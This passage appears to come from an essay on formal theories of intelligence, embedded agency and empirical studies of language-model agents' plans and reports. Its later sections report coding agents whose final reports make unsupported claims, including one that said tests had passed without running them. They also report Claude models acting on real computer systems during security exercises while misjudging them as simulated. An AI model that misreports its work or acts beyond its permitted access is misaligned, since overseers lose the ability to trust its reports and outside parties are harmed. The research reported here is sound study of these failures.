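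Proponents of the universal account could also accept that groups are intelligent, and Genewein and colleagues already use large groups of experts as the standard for superintelligence. They would reject only Evans and colleagues' further claim that intelligence is not a single quantity. A hospital could have a score on the universal scale even if it earned it only because its doctors, nurses and software noticed different things.

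## Can the mathematics describe an agent inside its world?

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent can be a program, a nurse or a whole hospital, but there must be a boundary between it and its environment. The agent sends only actions across this boundary and receives only observations and rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison between AIXI, the ideal agent, and someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and does not expect the game to change their brain.

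Real systems have no such protection. A flood could ruin the computers that run the hospital's assistant, and an engineer could rewrite its instructions while it is working. AIXI can predict that an action will bring no further reward, and on one reading of its probabilities it can allow for the interaction ending, but no event in the environment can alter its policy. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may take serious risks if it does not recognise that outside events can change its memory or its computer. For example, an assistant told to free up disk space might delete the files it runs on.

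AIXI is also incomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that it is not even "limit computable", meaning no program can produce a series of guesses at its actions that is sure to settle on the right ones. A slightly suboptimal version is limit computable, but it is still not among AIXI's hypotheses.

### When two ideal agents meet

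Suppose two AIXIs repeatedly play matching pennies. Each shows one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. To do well, each must predict what the other will show, so each tries to work out which program its opponent is running. But no program can reproduce an AIXI, so every hypothesis either player considers is false.

AIXI's predictions are certain to converge on the truth only if it assigns the truth some probability from the start. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding a missing opponent to an agent's list of possible opponents does not help. If the first agent adds the second agent's policy, its own best policy may change. The second agent must then add that new policy, which may change its own best policy, and so on. The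 list therefore has to contain the best replies to itself from the start.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which two agents learn to predict each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some particular round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is a policy of the same kind, so each player's policy is among those the other considers possible, and they learn to predict each other. If they also consider tit-for-tat possible, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the policies they consider.

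An agent can still predict fairly well without a grain of truth, that is, when the truth is not on its list of hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that the agent's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's starting probability. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,024, for example, the agent's total loss can exceed its loss by at most ten bits, however many predictions the agent makes. But the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may never identify what causes what. The known proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume that the truth is on the list.

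### Letting the world compute the agent

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary in two stages. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent can propose what its code should be at the next step, but the environment determines what it becomes. A separate machine still runs the code. In the second stage the environment runs it too, so the agent gets only as much computing time as its world provides. What remains of the agent is a series of states, π₁, π₂ and so on, with the value

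V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over everything the agent could become next. The term ρ is the probability that the world will turn the agent into πₜ, given what it has been so far. The utility u measures how good the resulting history is, and γₜ is the weight on that moment. The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value among all programs below some maximum length.

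Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. The agent starts as a block of cells, some of which form a pattern called its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart, so a good starting block may need to detect and avoid them. The agent can die or drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between it and the rest of the grid may soon disappear.

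This answers much of the situated critique. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) objects that the usual model assumes a clear distinction between agent and environment, although intelligent agents "do not spontaneously appear ready-made". In Orseau and Ring's framework, we can ask which worlds would probably have produced a given agent. An enactivist would be less satisfied, because the heart's survival matters only according to a utility function that the designer chose. Orseau and Ring note that the agent need not contain any representation of that function.

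The framework's main weakness is ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", and Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that they give no way to calculate it, because they assume nothing about what the agent observes. Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who studies the world from outside and picks the best program to put in it. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of being inside the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

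Self-reference also causes trouble for agents that can rewrite themselves. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied one such agent at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2014) summarises their results. If the agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the world, faulty reasoning can let it put off an important task for ever, because each version can use the same reasoning to leave the task to the next.

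### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem "embedded agency". They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no fixed input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same material as everything around her. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but Demski and Garrabrant offer a survey of unsolved problems for Emmy rather than a finished model.

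One of these problems arises in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent is a program that has access to its own code and is designed only to maximize the money it gets. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise it takes the ten.

An agent that searches for long enough will take the $5, even though the ten seems the obvious choice. This happens because it can prove the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent proved this, it would take the five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent would not have taken the ten. A proof of the statement would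 therefore make the statement true, and the agent can prove this about itself. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this much about a statement can also prove the statement, so the agent eventually finds the proof.

People avoid this mistake, and Demski and Garrabrant think we do not yet understand how. Alexei avoids it because his own choice is not one of the facts in the game he is reasoning about.

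"Embedded Agency" objects that AIXI succeeds by being bigger than its world, which makes it a doubtful guide to agents that are smaller than theirs. The objection is not that AIXI is impossible to run, since a computer scientist may learn something about faster algorithms by studying a hopelessly slow one. The paper compares the position of Emmy, its example of an agent inside its world, to drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong, so no definite map can be accurate.

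### Reflective oracles

Letting the map be random avoids this problem. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, will output 1 with probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

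Leike and colleagues test this on a program that queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would then always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly one half.

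Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce answers that get closer and closer to the oracle's, although nobody can tell at any point how close they are. They use such an oracle to construct a list of policies that includes every computable policy and the best replies to beliefs about the list. A version of AIXI with access to the oracle can therefore consider that its opponent may be another agent of the same kind.

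MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) describes how such agents reach a Nash equilibrium when they play each other, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. These early agents treat other agents as an ordinary part of the environment.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the proofs to agents that have to learn. It reports that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved the classic result for players who know the game but not each other's strategies, and it proves that such players come close to a Nash equilibrium. If the players do not know the game either, a grain of truth is not enough, because false fears like those in a dogmatic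 prior can still keep an agent from exploring. Thompson sampling addresses this. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this also approach an equilibrium, but the random exploration can be dangerous.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Kim and Lee also use one to supply the grain of truth for their reward-predicting agent. The serious limitation is that agents with a reflective oracle still have unlimited computing power and so know every consequence of their beliefs, whereas Emmy has to reason with a brain that fits inside her world.

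### An agent that predicts itself

An agent with a reflective oracle can treat other agents as part of the world, but it is still outside that world itself. Perhaps the simplest way to put it inside is to use the same mixture of hypotheses to predict both the agent's actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter tried this with a variant called joint AIXI and proved that it can fail in a very easy environment, which only repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the mixture assigns to a matching percept does not converge to one. The sequences in the proof are incomputable and come from an adversary, so joint AIXI might never produce them. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one also lets the mixture learn any deterministic environment of this kind. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice.

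Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, add an oracle to joint prediction. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the whole sequence of actions and percepts and so describes the agent as well as its environment. The agent forecasts by averaging the universes' predictions, giving more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. The programs that generate the universes can consult the oracle about this average, so some universes can contain agents that use the forecast, even though it is an average over those same universes.

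Meulemans and colleagues prove that this circular definition has a solution, which was not guaranteed. They also prove that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities in any universe on the list, including those where other agents are predicting it while it predicts them.

The new model changes what the agent does as well as what it predicts. Suppose two copies of an AI system play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent outside the world treats the other player's choice as settled, so defecting always looks better, by 1 or 2 points. Meulemans and colleagues' agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If it thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points and defecting is worth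 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, so it cooperates.

A universe that contains two copies of one program has a shorter description than one that contains two unrelated programs of the same size. Because the agent prefers simpler descriptions, it already favours the hypothesis that the other player is similar to it, without needing to be told. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this link between the agent and its surroundings exists for any reference machine.

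The framework is still highly idealised. Programs can consult the new oracle only a limited number of times for each bit they output, so agents that use it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed planning depth may never learn the best policy if the reference machine is unfavourable, even when the true universe is among those the agent considers. Being inside the world can also make an agent's false fears worse. The agent may come to believe that departing from its habits is a sign that it lives in a bad universe, so it never departs from them and never discovers that the belief is false.

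Some of Emmy's difficulties also remain. The universes still consist of strictly alternating actions and percepts, which assumes the fixed channels that she lacks. A universe gives probabilities for the agent's later actions, so it could include an engineer who rewrites the agent. But when the agent plans all the way ahead, it assumes that it will carry out whichever policy it selects.

Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between the ideal agent and current language-model agents, since both predict a single stream of actions and observations. They differ mainly in how they learn. The ideal agent updates exact probabilities over one continuous lifetime, while developers train a language model by adjusting its weights on batches of separate episodes. Whether such training can closely approximate the ideal is an open problem.

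### Software and its interpreter

Michael Timothy Bennett makes a more basic objection. What software does depends on its interpreter, the hardware and other software that carry out its instructions, so the same string of bits might play chess on one machine and crash another. Bennett argues that judging the intelligence of software apart from its interpreter repeats mind-body dualism, with software as the mind and hardware as the body.

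This is a good objection to claims about a program or a trained network on its own. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. But Legg and Hutter define an agent by its behaviour, which already includes the effects of whatever interprets the agent's code.

The weights still depend on an interpreter, because the length of an environment's description depends on the reference machine. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) starts from an environment that can run any program, treats the agent as one of the computations running there, and proposes measuring complexity with the environment itself as the reference machine. This makes the choice of language much less arbitrary and places the interpreter inside the world. But applying it to our own world would require knowing how our world computes things, which is close to the knowledge of ρ that Orseau and Ring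 lacked.

### The photocopier as a problem in probability

Suchman's photocopier is a useful test of the formalism, because we know what went wrong. The program treated a closed cover as proof that the user had understood the instructions so far. Suppose instead that it had used probabilities. The figures here are invented. Before any signal arrives, the probability that the user has understood is 0.8. The machine detects a closed cover with probability 0.95 if the user has understood and 0.6 if not. After it detects one, Bayes' rule gives

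P(understood | closed) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.76 / 0.88 ≈ 0.86

The original design in effect assumed that the probability of understanding was 1. The difference matters if the machine can ask a question. Suppose a misunderstanding wastes five minutes of the user's time, and a question on the screen takes half a minute and always reveals any misunderstanding. If the probability is 0.86, going ahead without asking wastes an average of about 0.14 × 5 = 0.7 minutes, so the machine should ask. Asking is only worthwhile when the probability is below 0.9, so a machine that assumes 1 will never ask.

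The calculation also shows why the program did not recover as more signals arrived. People who have misunderstood the copier press Start about as readily as people who have understood it. A signal that is equally likely either way leaves the probability at 0.86, however often it occurs. The remark "So it made four of the first?" would have moved the probability a great deal, but the machine could not detect it. Probability therefore represents partial access well. It measures the machine's uncertainty and helps designers work out which extra observations would be worth adding.

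The figure of 0.6 is harder to justify. Before designers can estimate how often a misunderstanding leaves the cover closed, they have to think of the misunderstanding. They could set aside some probability for misunderstandings they have missed, say 0.05, and give 0.15 to the ones they know about. But they cannot say how likely a closed cover is in the unknown cases, so the answer could be anywhere from 0.84 to 0.89. That range is narrow enough to justify asking a question, but it does not help them decide what to ask.

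A defender of the universal account could correctly reply that AIXI's list already contains every computable pattern of user behaviour, but a real machine has to work with a short list. Bayes' rule moves probability between the hypotheses on the list and never adds a new one, and a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent inside its world must be able to think of new possibilities, a step the standard theory leaves out. Suchman's claim that nobody can list all the relevant circumstances in advance is about this step, so the formula neither supports nor refutes it.

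### Whether a prior is a standpoint

In subjective Bayesian statistics, a probability is someone's degree of belief, and the prior (the probability before the new evidence, here 0.8) can represent that person's earlier experience. In *Situated Bayes*, Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller (2025) suggest that this resembles Haraway's idea that knowledge comes from a particular position. They make the comparison cautiously, looking for "productive resonances (and dissonances) rather than snug correspondences".

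Haraway wanted people to state their positions so that others could examine them, and a published prior does this better than a bare conclusion. Suppose the copier's designer starts with a prior of 0.8, while a service engineer, who mostly meets people who are having trouble, starts with 0.5. After seeing a closed cover, the designer is at 0.86 and the engineer at 0.61. Both multiplied their odds by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, so anyone who checks their work can see that they agree about the evidence and differ only in what they believed beforehand.

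But a prior leaves out much of what Haraway meant. It shows how strongly a belief is held, but not who holds it, how they came to hold it or who can challenge it. Statisticians also tend to expect that enough data will remove differences between priors. If the designer and the engineer watch the same users for long enough, and neither has ruled out the truth, their predictions will converge. Haraway thought that people in different positions can notice different things, so she did not regard those positions as errors that more data should correct.

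The most important omission happens when people choose the question, before they assign any numbers. The designer and the engineer both ask whether the user understood the machine, but a user might ask whether the instruction made sense, and no prior over answers to the first question will answer the second. Schindler and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They call Bayes' theorem "non-situated" because the same abstract method can move from one setting to another, but they add that this abstraction gives the method a situation of its own. They think situated knowledge can show the relevance of things researchers left out to keep their variables tidy.

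Leike and Hutter call the universal measure "entirely subjective", but AIXI's prior is an odd sort of standpoint because it comes from the choice of a reference machine rather than from experience, such as working in a hospital or growing up in Lagos. A prior can represent the expectations that someone brings to the evidence, which are one part of a partial viewpoint. In the mathematics, the categories are given, and no term represents whether the people affected can object to them.

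### Why an ideal agent has no weak subjects

Partial ability is harder to represent in these models because they idealise reasoning. The hospital assistant can have every fact it needs and still produce a bad rota. AIXI may lack facts, but it immediately works out all the consequences of those it has, so it could not fail in this way. The same is true of an agent with a reflective oracle.

Demski and Garrabrant call uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs "logical uncertainty". For example, someone can know the rules of chess and still not know whether White can force a win. Standard probability theory does not allow for this, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the agent knows. This is hard to fix, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable reasoner can assign probabilities that are fully consistent with a rich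 enough logical theory.

Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which Orseau and Ring build on, comes closer to real systems. A program is bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same computer with the same limited time and memory. Such a program could well have a jagged profile, using most of its memory to read scans and leaving little for rotas. But the definition provides no method for finding that program, and Orseau and Ring's own version is uncomputable.

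Legg and Hutter's formula contains a separate value V(π, μ) for an agent in each environment. Together these values are a complete record of the agent's strengths and weaknesses, but the formula adds them into a single score. If scans and rotas have equal weight, an assistant that scores 1.0 on scans and 0.2 on rotas ties with one that scores 0.6 on both. A hospital would want the separate scores. The theory does not predict these for a given language model, so somebody has to test the model on both tasks.

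## Do language-model agents follow plans or circumstances?

Suchman had to work out what the photocopier's users intended from their talk and movements, because people rarely write down a plan for copying a page. Language-model agents often write a plan before they start. The harness logs every action, and the agents finish with a report for the user. Researchers can compare these records to see how often an agent departs from its plan and how it describes the work afterwards.

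### Plans and actions in 5,851 coding sessions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes this comparison for 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 agent actions, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. A small language model extracted the planned steps from the agents' prose, and the researchers sorted plans, actions and reports into six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing tasks, and other. They checked 50 passages by hand and found that about 81% of the extracted steps were in the text, which they considered good enough.

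They measured departure from the plan as

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

where P is the sequence of planned steps, |P| is its length and L is the log. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of steps that appear in both sequences in the same order, even if other steps come between them. Divergence is 0 if the agent took every planned step in order and 1 if it took none.

In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Both figures are based on types of action rather than exact steps. If an agent planned to run the tests but only ran a search command, the step would count as done, because both involve running a command. The true rate of abandonment could therefore be higher. But extraction errors could inflate the figures, since a step wrongly recorded as planned would count as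 abandoned if the agent never took it.

Divergence from a plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The odds ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.35, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that such divergence was a normal part of the work and not a fault, and they consider this consistent with Suchman's view that plans are resources for action.

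Abandoning a plan is also consistent with the view of Vera and Simon, who thought most plans were strategies that leave the details open. Suppose an agent plans to edit one file, reads it, and finds that the bug is in another. A competent agent would change course under both their account and the situated one, so we can't tell which is right from how often agents abandon their plans.

### What the reports leave out

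The final reports referred to only 9.4% of the agents' actions on average, largely because the reports were short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match at most one action, even if it was a claim to have updated twelve files, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of a 59-action log. In another test, a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, and its lists scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

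According to the abstract, neither figure depended on whether a person later had to correct the work, but reports left out 1.6 percentage points more in the corrected sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether the claims were true. They used simple rules to check claims that named a file or command, and a language model to judge most of the others. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, and the model failed this validation. It judged 67% of the claims to be supported by the log, while the researchers found support for only 36%. The two sets of verdicts agreed on 56% of the claims, compared with about 45% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185.

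They therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of claims lacked support. The true share was probably higher, because the model too often counted claims as supported. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them.

### A correlation that partly follows from the definitions

The most striking claim in the study is that reports drift back towards the plan when the agent has departed from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure this with a repair index,

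Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

where R is the sequence of actions that the report implies. The index is positive if the report has more in common with the plan than with the log. Its median was zero across 2,327 sessions, and it was positive in 38.7% of them. It rose with divergence, with a rank correlation of 0.55. They connect this with Suchman's observation that people reconstruct an orderly plan after the fact.

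Part of this correlation follows from the definitions of the two measures. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run, and ends with a report that implies it wrote and ran something. The table shows how the index changes with the log while the plan and report stay the same.

| Log | Divergence | Report's overlap with plan | Report's overlap with log | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, read, write, run, read | 0 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
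| Read, read, write, read | 0.33 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Read, read, read | 0.67 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 |

In the sessions in the top row, the log contains every planned step in order. The report therefore shares with the log anything it shares with the plan, so the index cannot be positive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat the negative median in these sessions as evidence that the reports track the agent's actions, but the median could not have been positive whatever the reports contained.

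The same reasoning limits the index in other sessions. If the longest match between plan and log leaves out k planned steps, the report can share at most k more steps with the plan than with the log. The index therefore cannot exceed k/|R|, which equals the divergence multiplied by |P|/|R|. With six planned steps and four claims, the maximum index is 0 for a divergence of 0, 0.5 for a divergence of one third, and 1 for a divergence of two thirds.

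A report that misses what happened is still a bad report, but the plan may not be the cause. An agent that ended every session with the same stock report, saying it had edited the code and run the tests, would produce the pattern in the table without consulting its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and found that 95% of the effect remained, but the ceiling also depends on how much the plan and log overlap. A better check would pair each plan and log with a report from a different session. The original correlation would be evidence that agents' reports lean towards their own plans only if it were stronger than the correlation in these mismatched records.

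### Plans as text and plans as control

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether plans influence agents by varying the plan across 21,120 software-repair runs. It used four models, most of them small or old by the standards of late 2026. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, and test the repair. Without a plan, Devstral-small still followed most of this sequence, while two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from reading the code to editing it. When the plan put editing before writing the test, Devstral-small still wrote the test first.

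This suggests a third possibility, that an agent may follow a routine it learned in training regardless of the plan or the bug. The written plan still had some influence, since all four models repaired fewer bugs without it, and reminders every five steps helped. GPT-5 mini also responded to circumstances, often skipping the reproducing test for easy bugs but following the plan more closely for hard ones.

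The harness can also change how much a plan matters. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four benchmarks, asking them to write a plan and then letting them choose one action at a time. On three of the benchmarks, 12% to 45% of runs followed the declared order, depending on the model and the tasks. The paper then tested harnesses that enforced the plan's structure. On simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 44% of the time without a plan, 48% with a plan as text, and 84% when the harness enforced a plan made of goals and subgoals.

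An agent can thus use or ignore a written plan, much as Suchman described, while a plan in the harness controls the order of work. Engineers can choose either arrangement, so evidence from one harness does not settle how language-model agents work in general. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. The rules that Oota and colleagues used to decide this agreed only weakly with two human annotators (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), but the annotators agreed about as weakly with each other (0.35). This difficulty is consistent with Suchman's view that plans are too vague to specify the actions that carry them out.

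Once an agent has written down a conclusion, it can follow that conclusion even when the fact behind it is changed. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers edited the finished reasoning of two small models so that a note saying a file was locked said it was unlocked. None of the edited traces led the model to move the file. In one, the notes listed alpha.log as unlocked but still gave report.txt as the only unlocked file, and the agent acted on that conclusion. The edit came after the plan, so the experiment tests how an agent uses its reasoning, not how it forms a plan.

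Text in an agent's reasoning has less influence on its behaviour once the agent strongly favours an action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted text for the agent's second-choice action into its reasoning. The agent always switched if it had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the action it would otherwise have taken, but it switched only 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95.

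Agents can also fail to use helpful information in their surroundings. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would find them. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, agents found the solutions in about 80% of runs but used them in only 37% to 50% of cases. In over 90% of attempts on another benchmark, agents saw a note about a command that returns the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer attributes this to a lack of curiosity. Some agents may instead have recognised the solutions and treated using them as cheating, which would also be a response to circumstances.

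### Agents that misjudged where they were

An agent can adapt every step to its surroundings and still be wrong about what they are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models, during security exercises, acted on real computer systems unrelated to the exercises. The models' instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

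Claude Mythos 5 saw many signs that it was on the real internet but kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each output from the run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the history, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest.

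An internal research model investigated more carefully but still wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It took 31% of the evidence from this investigation as signs of a real system, while a separate copy took 66% of the same evidence that way. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

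Some of the gap between the readings is reasonable. The instructions were evidence, so a model that had read them had reason to interpret an ambiguous output differently from a copy that hadn't. But contrary signs should together lower the model's confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation, then meets five independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:243, so the model should now be only 29% sure.

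Mythos 5's answers moved the other way for much of the run. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, soon after settling on a course of action, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the middle of the run it almost never did, although it had seen much more evidence that the systems were real. The model could explain each new sign of this as proof of how elaborate the simulation was, which makes such a belief very hard to correct.

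Changing a model's description of its surroundings did not always change its actions. When Anthropic added signs of a real system at one point, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 described the target as possibly real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued just as often. An unambiguous statement that it was dealing with the public internet always stopped its original course of action, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. For Opus 4.7, further signs that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it continued from about 69% to 23%.

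In July, Anthropic explained the incidents by saying that the models believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their own statements. The models' written reasoning may have been inaccurate, as coding agents' reports can be.

Suchman's photocopier also acted on an assumed situation, but it had no access to the users' remarks that would have corrected it. The Claude models did receive contrary evidence, and copies of two of them could recognise much of it when shown it piece by piece. Better access to evidence alone would therefore have helped the photocopier more than it helped the models.

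In this respect the models resemble the photocopier's users more than the machine, because both the models and the users fitted new evidence into their existing interpretation. The models were resourceful in choosing their next steps but slow to reconsider the reading of the situation that those steps depended on. Both a planner and a situated agent can fail in this way, because each has to act on some understanding of its situation.

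### Whether agents ask for what they don't know

Unlike the photocopier, a language-model agent can often ask its users what they are trying to do. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents ask when their instructions are incomplete. They took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints vague or missing, then ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for information or permission in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs under three of the harnesses and in 26.6% under the fourth. The harness affected the rate more than the model did, so how rarely an agent asks does not depend on the model alone.

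The effect of incomplete instructions depended on what was missing. Agents completed 77% of tasks with full instructions, but only 14% when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, they still completed 77%, but complied with the intended constraints in fewer than 5% of runs. Huang and colleagues judged the agents by rules the agents had never seen and gave them tools that made those rules easy to break, so the low compliance does not mean the agents were reckless. A person who did not think to ask would often have failed too. The results do show that an agent can finish a job without any sign that its instructions were incomplete.

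Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the fully specified task. Estimated success rose by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 points when the constraints were vague or missing, largely because agents seldom asked about constraints.

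Some models are more likely to ask questions when they have a tool for asking. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions with incomplete instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The models that asked usually did so about halfway through the task, when they might already have done work based on a wrong assumption. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes failures in which an agent that lacked the rule for sorting objects into boxes picked a box without asking for it.

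A request can also be a complete sentence and still leave out what the person wants. Someone who asks where a colleague is may really want to know whether she is free to talk. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a step in which the agent estimates the gap between the literal question and the likely need, and makes more enquiries if the gap seems large. On 100 such questions, this improved coverage of the unstated need by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain came from allowing these extra enquiries, and the agent's list of suggested enquiries did not help. The main tests used an old, small model, so the step might help a current model less.

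These results suggest that designers should check whether an agent can notice that it lacks something important. If no one tells a hospital assistant which nurses cannot work nights and it still produces a complete rota, it may have failed to notice the omission.

### An experiment to separate plans from circumstances

None of these studies varies the plan and the surroundings independently. Liu and colleagues changed the plan and kept the bug the same, while Anthropic changed the evidence under a fixed plan. A better experiment would start every run from the same saved point and change the plan and the surroundings separately.

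Suppose the hospital's assistant has to fill a gap in Friday's rota, and two nurses, Amal and Ben, are equally suitable. Its written plan is to ask Amal in half the runs and Ben in the other half. In half of each group, the calendar shows that the nurse named in the plan is on leave. The assistant has to open the calendar before it can contact anyone, so it cannot miss the leave by failing to look. The table shows whether its choice of nurse should change under four explanations of its behaviour.

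| What guides the choice | Different plan, both nurses available | Same plan, named nurse on leave |
|---|---|---|
| The written plan alone | Changes | Stays the same |
| Circumstances alone | Stays the same | Changes |
| A fixed routine from training, such as asking the first nurse on the list | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| A plan that the agent revises when necessary | Changes | Changes |

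If the first nurse on the list is the one on leave, an agent guided by circumstances will choose the other, while one with a fixed routine will still ask the first. Researchers would need to vary the order of the names to tell a routine from a preference for one nurse. They would also need controls for the plan's length and wording. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), which replayed recorded runs with the plan removed, recommends replacing the plan in turn with filler of the same length, a shuffled version and a paraphrase. Otherwise, an agent might act differently only because its input was shorter.

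The bottom row fits both Suchman's view and Vera and Simon's. To learn more about how the agent adapts, researchers could let it read the calendar and rewrite its plan, then swap in a different workable plan before it acts. If the agent follows the substitute, its adaptation depends on the written plan. If it still does what it had planned, it must be relying on something else, such as the calendar or an unwritten plan. Behaviour alone may not show which, for the same reason that Suchman's videotapes could not rule out unconscious plans, so researchers would also have to examine the model's internal activity.

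## Does ability carry over to new situations?

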